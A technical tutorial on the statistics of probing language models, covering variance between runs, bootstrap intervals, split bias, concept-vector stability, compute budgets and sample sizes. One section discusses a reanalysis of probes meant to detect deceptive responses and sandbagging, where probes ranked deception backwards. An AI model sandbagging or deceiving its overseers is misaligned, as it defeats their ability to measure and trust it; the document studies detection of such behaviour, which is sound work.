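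They then averaged up to 100 runs and compared the precision of the average with that of "ideal" runs, which change everything, including the search for hyperparameters (settings such as the penalty strength). When only the starting weights changed, the average was never more precise than an average of about two ideal runs. With new data splits, the limit was between 2 and 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameter search changed, the limit was between 2 and 100 ideal runs. By the formula above, a limit of two runs corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

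The earlier example shows why this works. The spread was 3.1 points from the test questions, 2 from the training examples and 0.1 from the starting weights. Suppose the three variances add up.

| What changes in each of 20 runs | Observed spread | True standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Starting weights and training questions | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Starting weights, training and test questions | 3.7 | 0.8 |

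*Percentage points, calculated from invented spreads. Each redraw uses fresh questions.*

The experiment with the smallest observed spread has the least precise average. All three experiments need the same number of runs, but the last needs many more labelled questions.

Repeating the hyperparameter search takes a long time for neural networks. For Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 runs with a separate search each took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that shared one search. Time is much less of an obstacle for probes. Hase and colleagues describe the runtime of their probing experiments as negligible, because they had saved the activations. An experimenter can therefore choose the layer and the penalty again in every run.

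Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend replacing the fixed test set with repeated draws. Each run draws a training set from the pool with replacement and tests on the questions it did not draw, which are about 37% of the pool if the training draw is as large as the pool. However, even their ideal runs all use one finite dataset, and they estimate the average score over all splits of that dataset. More runs can make this estimate as precise as one likes, but they don't remove the uncertainty that Nadeau and Bengio describe in conclusions about new questions.

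### Resampling questions and probes together

Hase and colleagues used a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test questions and the trained probes together. The results from their five seeds form a table with one row per question and one column per probe. In the invented example below, with four questions and three probes, 1 is a correct answer, 0 is a wrong one, and a dash means the question was in that probe's training set.

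| | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 1 | – | 1 |

The accuracy is the average of the nine available results, 67%. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw four rows with replacement, for example questions 1, 3, 3 and 4.
2. Draw three columns with replacement, for example probes A, B and B.
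3. Average the results where these rows and columns meet, ignoring the dashes. Here, four of eight available results are correct, so the accuracy is 50%.
4. Repeat this many times. Hase and colleagues did so 100,000 times.

The distribution of these averages gives the confidence interval. Drawing new rows simulates choosing different test questions, and drawing new columns simulates using different training draws and seeds. The interval therefore includes the variation from the choice of test questions. The standard deviation across five runs misses most of this variation because the runs use nearly the same questions.

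To compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones, Hase and colleagues drew the same rows from both tables, because both kinds of training were tested on the same questions. This keeps a lucky draw of easy test questions from looking like an advantage of either kind of training. They drew the columns separately, because seed 1 in one table has no connection with seed 1 in the other.

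Resampling many times cannot make up for having only five probes. Drawing five probes from five with replacement gives only 126 different combinations, ignoring order. It also makes the variance between probes about 20% too small on average. The method treats the probes as independent, although their training questions came from the same pool.

### Truth probes that score below chance

Drawing the training and test sets from one fixed pool can also bias the average score. An example came up in the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post by Marks (2024) on the forum LessWrong. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which should destroy most of what the model had learned, and trained probes on its activations. He used 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, training on a random 80% of each set and testing on the rest. Some of the accuracies,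 apparently including those of the probes for truth, were below 50%.

A commenter objected that a probe that finds only noise should learn to always give the more common label, so its accuracy should never fall below 50%. Marks suggested that the probe had learned chance patterns involving particular words. A linear probe with 5,120 dimensions can normally fit any labels on 2,400 training statements, so it can easily pick up such patterns. Suppose the full dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, but most of those in the training set happen to be true. The probe may then learn to label statements about India "true", and it would get most of the India statements in the test set wrong, because most of them must be false.

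Suppose there are ten statements about India, five of them true, and the split puts eight in the training set. The two test statements have the same label in 4/9 of all splits. Most of the training statements then have the opposite label, and a probe that predicts the more common label gets both test statements wrong. In the remaining 5/9, the test set has one of each, and the probe gets one right. Its average accuracy is 28%. A statement and its negation are an extreme case, because if only one is in the training set, the one in the test set always has the opposite label.

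The same reasoning applies to the commenter's objection. If the pool is exactly balanced, the label that is more common in the training set is less common in the test set. With 2,400 training and 600 test statements, this mismatch would lower accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Small groups, such as the statements about India, are therefore a more likely cause of a large drop.

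Repeating the experiment doesn't reduce the bias, because it affects every random split in the same way. A hundred splits would give an average accuracy below 50% with a small standard error, which could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that the probe had learned the opposite of truth.

The commenter proposed drawing the training and test statements separately from the full dataset, with replacement, for example 500 and 100 from each set of 1,500. A surplus of true statements in the training draw then no longer implies a shortage in the test draw. But about 28% of the test statements will also be in the training set. A probe that memorised those and guessed on the others would score about 64%, so a score above 50% would not show that the probe detects truth, although the check can still show whether the split caused the reversal. Keeping all statements about India on the same side of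 the split would avoid both problems for that word.

Marks instead ran the probes on 10,000 new inputs, each consisting of generated text followed by words such as "true" or "banana". Marks described this mainly as a check that a larger dataset does not produce accuracies far below 50%. Because the texts and labels also changed, the check does not isolate the effect of the split.

### Choices that every run shares

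Repeated runs also cannot reveal the effect of a decision the experimenter makes the same way every time. In a 2026 reanalysis of deception probes, this decision was which tokens to average over. The original experiment trained probes on honest and deceptive responses in role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). On five models, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones.

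Those probes used the average activation over the whole response. The reanalysis trained separate probes on this average and on the average over only the last four tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AUROC on the same 912 responses was 0.221 with the whole response and 0.577 with the last four tokens. More runs with the whole response would give a more precise estimate of that method's AUROC, which is probably near 0.22, but they would not show that averaging over the last four tokens gives a higher one.

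The averaging method changed the direction of another effect. Replacing every response with a short standard sentence containing the same answer raised the AUROC to 0.428 when the probe used the whole response, but lowered it to 0.385 when the probe used the last four tokens. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). This interval comes from resampling the test responses with the trained probes fixed, so it excludes variation from the training draw. The result may also be specific to some models, since the standard sentence barely changed the whole-response AUROC in exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B.

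The same experiment had two other problems that repetition would not have revealed. First, the code treated some training responses as new messages instead of continuations of existing ones. Correcting this changed the difference only from 0.400 to 0.395, but the experimenter had to rerun the corrected code to learn that. Second, a score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946 on the test responses, so a probe could rank the responses well, or consistently backwards, by detecting their source.

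Researchers can find such effects by deliberately changing the decision. If the results differ as much as they did here, reporting them separately is better, because the average of 0.221 and 0.577 does not represent either method.

### Averaging scores or averaging probes

The average score of ten probes estimates how well a typical probe performs. An ensemble, which is a new probe made by averaging the ten probes themselves, can perform much better than any of them.

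The difference-of-means probe shows this most clearly. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, probes trained on 100 examples per class had an average accuracy of 79%. If ten of these probes share no training examples, the average of their weights is exactly the difference of means for all 1,000 examples per class, and a probe with those averaged weights has an accuracy of 95%. Reporting 95% as the result of an experiment with 100 examples per class would be wrong, because the ensemble used ten times as many.

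Averaging probes helps less when their training sets overlap. Averaging many difference-of-means probes trained on samples from one pool gives approximately the probe trained on the whole pool. For CCS, the experimenter must make the probes' signs consistent before averaging, or probes with opposite signs will cancel out.

An ensemble also has its own run-to-run variance. To measure it, the experimenter would have to build several ensembles, each from new training draws, and compare their scores. Neither the spread of the ten original probes nor their standard error measures this variance.

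### The mean or the best seed

The best score rises with the number of seeds even if the method stays the same. If scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score is on average 4.7 points above the mean with 5 seeds, 7.5 points with 20, and 10 points with 100. A method run with 100 seeds can therefore seem better than an equally good one run with 5.

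Part of this advantage can be real. In the earlier example, the training draw changes the true accuracy by 2 points, and a separate test draw for each run adds 3.1 points of noise. With a mean of 75%, the best of 20 runs will score about 82% on average. Only 30% of the variance between runs comes from true accuracy, so we can expect the selected probe to get about 77% on new questions. Of the 7 points it scored above the mean, about 2 come from higher true accuracy and 5 from a lucky test draw.

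The experimenter should therefore select the probe on validation questions and measure its accuracy on different questions, as Kramár and colleagues did with their Gemini probes. The resulting score fairly measures only a procedure that includes training 100 probes and keeping the best one. For comparisons between methods, Bouthillier and colleagues advise highlighting the best method and every other method whose result is statistically indistinguishable from it.

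## With limited compute, is it better to add training examples or runs?

Adding training examples and adding runs reduce different kinds of variation. With limited compute, the better choice depends on how large each kind is and how much compute each run takes.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied this choice directly in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines a concept activation vector as the direction a linear classifier learns when trained to separate the activations of examples that show a concept, such as photos of striped textures, from those of random examples. The classifier is a probe, and its weights are the vector.

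A second step, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), checks whether the concept affects the model's output. For example, to test whether stripes make an image model more likely to answer "zebra", the experimenter takes a set of zebra photos and calculates for each one whether the "zebra" output would rise or fall if the activation moved slightly in the direction of the vector. The TCAV score is the share of photos for which it would rise. A score near 1 means that stripes raise the "zebra" output, and a score near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect.

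Both the vector and the score depend on which random examples are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### How much the direction varies

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, a fixed set of concept examples and a growing number N of random examples. This is a common situation, because concept examples need labels (a widely used image dataset has about 50 per concept) while random examples are almost free. They make four assumptions:

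- The random examples lie on all sides of the average concept example.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough.
- The classifier's intercept adjusts at a certain rate to the growing imbalance between the two classes.
- The weight vector w approaches a fixed limit w∞ as N grows.

They prove that √N(w − w∞) then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance that doesn't depend on N. Under a further technical condition, the variance of the vector, summed over all its weights, falls as 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth. The last assumption already includes convergence, so the theorem only establishes its rate.

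The variance between runs doesn't include error from the concept examples, because every run uses the same ones. For the difference-of-means probe, the expected squared error with M concept examples and N random ones is s²d(1/M + 1/N), by the same reasoning as before. With 50 concept examples, going from 50 to 300 random ones reduces the variance between runs by 83%, but the total error by only 42%. With unlimited random examples, half of the original error would remain. Different runs can therefore produce similar directions that all share the same error. In further experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that more concept examples also made the vector more stable.

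In their main experiments, they varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value. They used image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models and two models that combine images and text. The vector's variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout. In tests on the census data, a stronger penalty lowered the variance further, while the classifier's starting weights had little effect.

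For stable directions, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend difference-of-means with as many random examples as the budget allows. On the census data, this method gave the most stable vector for a given computing time. They also cite Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), whose *FastCAV* reports an average speed-up of about 46 times over older methods.

### Does the TCAV score stop becoming more stable?

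For the TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of training examples. They report that the score's variance stayed roughly constant in most settings as the number of examples grew. They attribute this mainly to "borderline points", inputs for which a small move along the concept vector would hardly change the model's output, so a slightly different vector can flip the sign of the effect.

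However, the curves they fitted to their results show a clear decline in many settings. The curves have the form a/N + b, where b is the part of the variance that more random examples cannot reduce.

| Model and layer | Logistic regression, N = 10 | Logistic regression, N = 300 | Difference of means, N = 10 | Difference of means, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
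| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 19.0 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 23.6 | 15.4 | 21.2 | 3.9 |

*Spread of the TCAV score between runs, in percentage points, calculated from the curves of Wenkmann and Garreau. ResNet-50 is an image classifier and BERT an older language model.*

If b were zero, the spread would fall by a factor of 5.5 between N = 10 and N = 300, as it does for difference-of-means on layer 4 of BERT. The spread falls least, by a factor of 1.5, for logistic regression on the same layer. These figures are rough, and a few other fitted constants in the paper are identical for two different methods, which suggests copying errors.

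The theoretical argument for a constant variance is also incomplete, because the sign of an input's effect stays random at every N only if the effect under the limiting vector is exactly zero. Otherwise, the sign stabilizes as N grows. For example, if the wrong sign occurs in 16% of runs at N = 100, it will occur in about 2% at N = 400 and 0.1% at N = 900.

With many inputs whose effects are spread smoothly around zero, the share close enough to zero to flip shrinks as 1/√N, and the share of pairs in which both inputs can flip shrinks as 1/N. Covariances between pairs then make up most of the score's variance, so the variance should also fall roughly as 1/N. With few inputs, the variances of individual inputs matter more, and their contribution falls only as 1/√N. This slower decline could look like a plateau between N = 10 and N = 300.

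Some of the plateau may also come from the classifier. For logistic regression on layer 2 of ResNet-50, the fitted curve for the variance of the vector itself is 7.71/N + 0.0999. At N = 300, the constant accounts for 80% of this variance, although the theorem implies that it should be zero for large N. The variance was probably not yet shrinking in proportion to 1/N. Difference-of-means has much smaller constants for the vector and, in the settings in the table, for the score.

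### Splitting a fixed number of examples

To test the advice about using several runs, Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random examples into s equal groups, trained one classifier on each and averaged the TCAV scores. The variance of the average fell as s increased. They explain that averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

But each run then has only 2,000/s examples, so its own variance rises. If a run with N examples has variance a/N + b, the average of s runs that share R examples has variance

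(as/R + b) / s = a/R + b/s

Splitting the examples across more runs therefore reduces only the part that comes from b. For logistic regression on layer 2 of ResNet-50, the fitted constants imply a standard error of 3.7 points for one run with 2,000 examples and 0.7 points for 50 runs with 40 examples each. For difference-of-means on layer 4 of BERT, where b is almost zero, the standard error is 1.5 points however the examples are split. Both calculations extrapolate because the fits cover only N up to 300.

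### The best number of examples per run

The calculation above ignores the overhead of each run. Suppose that a run with n training examples has a score with variance a/n + b and costs f + cn, where f is the overhead and c the cost per example. A budget B pays for B/(f + cn) runs. If they are independent, the average score has variance

(a/n + b)(f + cn) / B = (ac + bf + af/n + bcn) / B

Only the last two terms depend on n. The term af/n falls as n grows, because larger runs spend less of the budget on overhead. The term bcn rises, because there are fewer runs to average out b. Setting the derivative, −af/n² + bc, to zero gives the best number of examples:

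n* = √(af / (bc))

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village they visit.

If b is zero and f is not, the variance always falls as n grows, so a single run with all the examples is best. If f is zero and b is not, the variance always rises with n, so it is best to do as many runs as possible, each with the smallest usable training set. If both are zero, only the total number of examples matters.

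For logistic regression on ResNet-50, the fitted constants are a = 0.0396 and b = 0.00134 for layer 2, and a = 0.0784 and b = 0.000583 for layer 3. If we assume that starting a run takes as much compute as processing 50 examples, n* is √(0.0396 × 50 / 0.00134) = 38 for layer 2 and 82 for layer 3.

| Examples per run | Runs | Standard error, layer 2 | Standard error, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 167 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
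| 40 | 111 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 77 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

*Percentage points of TCAV score, for a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 examples and an overhead of 50 examples per run.*

An overhead of 50 examples is plausible. Wenkmann and Garreau report that doubling the number of runs, with the same total number of examples, raised computing time by a factor of about 1.5. In this model of computing time, that happens when the overhead of each original run takes as long as its examples. They don't state how many examples those runs had.

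The exact values matter little, because the variance changes slowly near n*. Using half or twice n* examples raises the standard error by at most 6%, and using a quarter or four times n* raises it by at most 25%. Since n* grows with the square root of f, quadrupling the overhead only doubles n*.

For an ordinary probe with a fixed number of test questions per run, b is mostly variance from the draw of test questions. More test questions can reduce that variance just as well as more runs. Several runs are better only when some variation would remain however many training and test questions were added, such as variation from the starting weights in CCS or from the prompt's wording. Otherwise, one large run is at least as precise as several small runs that use the same total number of new questions. The experimenter still needs several runs to measure the spread.

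### The number of examples also changes the score

In the formula, n affects only the variance, but a probe trained on 40 examples usually also has a lower expected score than one trained on 4,000. In the difference-of-means example with 4,096 dimensions, 100 runs with 100 training examples per class and 200 new test questions each give an average accuracy of 79%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. A single run with the same total number of training examples, 10,000 per class, gives about 97.5%, with a spread of 1.1 points. The 100 runs have the smaller standard error, but their average is almost 19 points below the 97.7% that a probe could reach with unlimited data.

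The experimenter should therefore choose the smallest acceptable n before applying the formula. Testing whether a probe can read truth from the activations at all requires an n large enough for the learning curve to have nearly flattened. In Wu and Wei's fitted curve for false statements on a 7B model, about 64% of the distance between chance and the best possible AUROC remains at 40 examples. An experiment that measures how well a probe works with 40 labels has to use n = 40.

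If the smallest acceptable n is above n*, it is the best choice, because the variance for a given budget increases as n rises above n*. If the smallest acceptable n is below n*, the experimenter can use n*, unless the research question requires a particular training size.

The same caution applies to comparing two probe types, because their ranking can change with the number of examples, as it did for Wu and Wei. More runs at 40 examples would only make the experimenter more confident about the ranking at that size.

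### When the activations are already stored

In most probing experiments, running the language model takes the most compute. After storing the activations, the experimenter can fit a small linear probe in seconds or less. Repeated runs take much longer when the examples are in the prompt, because the model has to process every question again for each selection of examples. Hase and colleagues needed about 10 hours on four GPUs for a typical experiment of this kind, with 2,000 questions and five random selections, or about 2 hours per selection.

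Here the experimenter usually doesn't have to choose between examples and runs. They can use as many training examples as the pool and the question allow, then repeat the experiment until more runs hardly improve the average. Because the runs share a pool, the standard error approaches a limit that depends on the correlation r between runs. Getting within 5% of that limit takes about 10 runs if r is 0.5, 23 if r is 0.3, and 88 if r is 0.1. Any remaining compute is better used to compute activations for new questions, if labels are available.

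For a probe with 75% accuracy that makes the same mistakes in every run, enlarging the pool from 600 to 2,400 questions lowers the limit from 1.8 to 0.9 points.

### When labels are scarce

Hase and colleagues stopped at 160 training questions because their pool was small and each question used for training left one fewer for testing.

If there is time for only one split, a formula gives the most precise one. Let the training draw contribute a variance of a/n and the test draw t/m, where m is the number of test questions and n + m is the size of the pool. The sum is smallest when

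n / m = √(a / t)

As an invented example, suppose that accuracy is 75% and that the training draw causes a spread of 2 points with 200 training questions. Then a is 800 and t is 1,875, in squared percentage points, and the best split of 400 questions is 158 for training and 242 for testing. The total spread is 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 for an even split. The split hardly affects precision in this range, so the experimenter can choose it mainly by how many training examples the probe needs.

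With stored activations, cross-validation largely avoids the conflict because it uses every question for both training and testing. The table shows this for the difference-of-means probe with a balanced pool of 600 questions.

| Procedure | Training questions per run | Questions tested in total | Average accuracy | Spread from the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 200 | 400 | 79% | 2.0 |
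| One split | 400 | 200 | 86% | 2.5 |
| Five folds | 480 | 600 | 87% | 1.4 |
| Ten folds | 540 | 600 | 88% | 1.3 |

*Calculated for d = 4,096 and D = 4s. Spreads are approximate and in percentage points.*

Going from 200 to 400 training questions in a single split improves the probe but makes the measurement less precise. Using five folds improves both the probe and the precision but requires five fits instead of one, and using ten folds adds little more. A final probe trained on all 600 questions would have an accuracy of 89%, which is close to the average score from five folds.

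Repeated random splits have a similar effect. If each run trains on 160 of the 603 college questions and tests on the rest, five random splits leave fewer than one question untested on average. If the probes make the same mistakes in every run and are right half the time, averaging the five runs lowers the spread from the test questions from 2.4 to 2.1 points. With only 603 questions, that spread can't fall below 2.0 points, so more runs would barely reduce it.

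Someone who can afford more labels should normally label more questions rather than run more splits. New questions improve both the probe and the test, and they reduce the error that all splits share.

### When every run needs new model passes

Stored activations can't be reused across runs that differ in something that changes the activations, such as the prompt's wording or the language model's weights. The model then has to process every training and test question again for each run, so adding training examples leaves enough compute for fewer runs.

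Suppose an experimenter wants to know how well a truth probe works on average across prompt wordings. Each run in a pilot study uses a new wording and new questions. After subtracting the variance from the test draw, the variance of the scores is 25 with 50 training questions and 13 with 200 (invented numbers, in squared percentage points). If the training draw contributes a/n with n training questions and the wording contributes b, then a/50 + b = 25 and a/200 + b = 13, which gives a = 800 and b = 9. With 200 training questions, the training draw contributes a variance of 4 and the wording contributes 9, and more training questions would not reduce the wording's contribution.

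If the experimenter decides on 200 training questions, processing them becomes part of the overhead. The formula for n* then gives the best number of test questions. With an accuracy of 75%, the test draw has a variance of 1,875/m, so 1,875 takes the place of a. The variance that test questions don't reduce is 4 + 9 = 13, and the overhead is 200 passes plus, say, another 50 for starting the run:

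m* = √(1,875 × 250 / 13) = 190

With this design, a budget of 10,000 passes allows about 23 runs and gives a standard error of 1.0 points. Testing 1,000 questions per run would allow only 8 runs and raise the standard error to 1.4, while testing 50 would allow 33 runs and raise it to 1.2. The calculation assumes that every run uses new questions, which means almost 9,000 in total for the best design.

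A pilot with only a few runs estimates these variances very roughly. The estimate of b can even be negative, in which case it is natural to use zero instead. A rough estimate is usually good enough because the optimum is so flat.

The best design can be very different when each run has much less or much more overhead. If a model learns from a handful of examples in its prompt, choosing new ones takes almost no extra compute, so changing them as often as possible, even for every test question, gives the most precise average. That no longer holds if the software processes the shared examples once and reuses the result, because each new selection then adds overhead. If each run requires retraining the language model, the overhead is so large that the experimenter should use every available question to train and test the probe for each model.

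## How many runs and questions are needed to say that one probe beats another?

The number of runs needed to compare two probes depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from run to run. This difference can vary much less than either score does if both probes get the same training and test questions as each other in each run.

### Comparing probes on the same draws

Suppose that two probes have these accuracies in five runs (invented numbers), and that each run uses one draw of questions for both:

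| Run | Probe A | Probe B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 75 | 3 |
| 2 | 76 | 77 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| 4 | 79 | 80 | 1 |
| 5 | 73 | 75 | 2 |
| Mean | 74 | 76 | 2 |
| Variance | 12.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

If we ignore the pairing, the difference between the means has a standard error of √(12.5/5 + 7.0/5) = 2.0 points, so a 2-point advantage could easily be chance. The paired differences have a spread of only 1.0 point and a standard error of 1.0/√5 = 0.45, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points. The gain comes from the last term in

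Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here the covariance is 9.25, because both probes did well in run 4 and badly in run 3. If the two scores did not rise and fall together, pairing would not help. Using the same seed number for both probes helps only if the seed selects the same questions for both.

### How many runs?

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Let s be the spread of the paired differences and Δ the true difference. After R runs, the mean difference has a standard error of s/√R. The usual test calls it significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, so

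R = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)²

With a spread of 3 points and a true difference of 2 points, this gives 7.84 × 2.25 = 17.6, or about 18 runs. The exact number is closer to 20 because the experimenter has to estimate the spread from the same runs. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 71 runs.

With three runs and a spread of 3 points, a mean difference is significant only if it exceeds 7.5 points. With five runs, the threshold is 3.7 points.

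A small pilot study gives a poor estimate of s, which the formula requires. If five pilot runs have a spread of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread means that between 7 and 146 runs may be needed. Comparing many probes also increases the number of runs needed. Five layers form ten pairs, and a common correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which increases the number of runs in the example from 18 to 30.

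The formula assumes independent runs, which runs from a shared pool are not.

### How many questions?

To compare two trained probes on one test set, researchers often use McNemar's test. It depends only on the questions that exactly one of the probes answers correctly. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. For example, if B alone is right on 24 of 200 questions and A alone on 12, the statistic is 144/36 = 4.0, so B's 6-point advantage is just significant.

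Let q be the share of questions that exactly one probe answers correctly. The number of test questions needed for 80% power is then about

m = 7.84 × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

| Questions that only one probe gets right | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| Separate test sets, accuracy about 80% | 25,100 each | 6,300 each | 1,000 each |

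*Test questions needed for 80% power, calculated from the formula.*

Two good probes of the same kind usually make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them on the same test set takes far fewer questions. We can't calculate q from their accuracies alone, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can largely cancel, as they did in Khatri's reruns.

A significant result in McNemar's test applies only to the two trained probes being compared. To claim that one type of probe is better than another, researchers need several training draws, enough questions, and an analysis that accounts for variation in both, such as the block bootstrap.

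### Estimating the sample size from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a method for deciding how much data a comparison needs:

1. Collect a small dataset, train and test both probes on it, and calculate the difference in accuracy.
2. If the difference is tiny, such as 0.5 points, repeat the pilot or use cross-validation to check whether there is any difference at all.
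3. Otherwise, find the training-set size at which each probe's accuracy should be within half the observed difference of the best accuracy its type can reach. The ranking of the two probes should then be stable.
4. Add validation and test questions. With their ratio of 4:1:1, the full dataset is 1.5 times the size of the training set.

Step 3 uses a generalization bound, a theorem that limits how far a trained classifier is likely to be from the best one of its type:

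n = 8 ln(2F/δ) / difference²

F is the number of possible classifiers, and δ, the permitted probability of failure, is set to 10⁻⁸. For a logistic regression on 768 dimensions, the recommended number of training examples is about 384 / difference², or 38,400 for a difference of 10 points.

An error in calculating F undermines this guarantee. The classifier has 769 weights of 32 bits each, so F should be 2³² to the power of 769, but Zhu and colleagues calculate it as 2³² times 769. Correcting this would increase the recommendations about 360-fold.

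The better evidence comes from their simulations. They took probes from several seeds, repeatedly drew test questions, applied McNemar's test, and counted how often the result was significant. They used older text encoders, including BERT and GloVe (a set of fixed word vectors).

| Comparison | Task | Test questions that gave 80% power | Matching training set | Recommended training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
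| BERT or a copy trained on scrambled text | Detect swapped words | 256 | 1,024 | 17,000–50,000 |
| BERT or GloVe | Identify the tense | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,000–4.6 million |
| Logistic regression or small neural network | Classify sentence length | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,000–148,000 |
| Logistic regression or small neural network | Detect swapped words | Not reached with 16,384 | – | 801,000–7.8 million |

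*Results of Zhu and colleagues. The ranges are for pilots of different sizes.*

In the first three comparisons, the recommended training sets were 3 to 280 times as large as the simulations required, and someone paying for labels would want a much tighter estimate. In the fourth comparison, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two probes do not differ, which makes the recommendations for that comparison meaningless.

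The recommendations also depend on the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, a pilot with 256 test questions gave a difference of 4.9 points. One with 4,096 gave a difference of 0.9 points, which made the recommendation 29 times as large. Zhu and colleagues attribute such changes to individual training runs that went badly. In the smallest pilots, chance can produce a similar error. If two equally good probes disagree on 20% of 64 test questions, their accuracies will differ by an average of 4.5 points in either direction.

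A pilot is more useful for estimating q and the spread of the differences than for estimating Δ. The experimenter can set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If q is 20% and a 3-point difference would matter, the formula gives about 1,700 test questions.

It can also show how small a difference an existing dataset can detect. Most tasks in oLMpics, one of the suites in Zhu and colleagues' survey of probing datasets, have about 500 test questions. If q is 10%, that is enough to detect a difference of 4 points with 80% power, but not a difference of 2 points.

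### Description length as a steadier score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also account for the bits needed to convey it.

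Their online code does this by training the probe on growing parts of the data. Suppose there are 800 statements, half of them true (invented numbers):

1. The sender transmits the first 100 labels without a probe, at 1 bit each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on these 100 statements. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next 100 labels, at an average of 0.8 bits, or 80 bits in total.
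3. They retrain on all 200 statements. The next 200 labels take 0.6 bits each, or 120 bits.
4. They retrain on 400 statements. The last 400 labels take 0.4 bits each, or 160 bits.

The description length is 100 + 80 + 120 + 160 = 460 bits, compared with 800 without a probe. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Another probe might also end at 0.4 bits per label but learn faster, needing only 0.5 bits per label in step 2 and 0.4 in step 3, which would give a description length of 390 bits. Description length therefore reflects the whole learning curve, not only its end as accuracy does.

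The alternative is a variational code, which treats the probe's weights as random variables. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights' distribution, relative to a prior chosen in advance, plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech or, as a control, a tag assigned to the word at random.

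| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

*Results of Voita and Titov. Description lengths are in thousands of bits.*

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, although the real tags had a 43% shorter description. Voita and Titov also tested ten settings of probe size and depth and used five random seeds, and report that description length was more stable than accuracy. But they trained on 950,000 words, enough that the choice of training examples should hardly matter, so their results don't show whether description length is also more stable for a truth probe trained on 1,000 statements.

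Researchers later found problems with both codes. Zhu and colleagues note that the variational code depends on an arbitrary choice of prior. With a uniform prior, their probes usually gave every input the same label. The online code depends on the order of the data, and its early steps sometimes needed more bits than using no probe, especially when the first examples were unbalanced.

Small datasets make this worse. Voita and Titov's first step uses 0.1% of the data, which would be one sentence out of the 1,116 in the city example, so the next probe would have seen only one label. A larger first block avoids this, and averaging over several random orders takes little compute when the activations are stored.

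Researchers still use the method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), for example, describes its own description-length probe.

### Separating the effects of runs, questions and difficulty

A mixed-effects model can use every individual result instead of one average per run. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends such models for comparing trained language systems. The method also suits probes, although the paper does not test it on any.

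For two probes, the model might be

score = β + β_d·d + (β_c + β_cd·d)·c + b_s + b_r + ε

where d is the question's difficulty and c is 0 for probe A and 1 for probe B. The β terms are fixed effects, which are constants to estimate. The random effects b_s and b_r are the deviations of question s and run r from the average, and the model treats them as draws from normal distributions. ε is the remaining noise.

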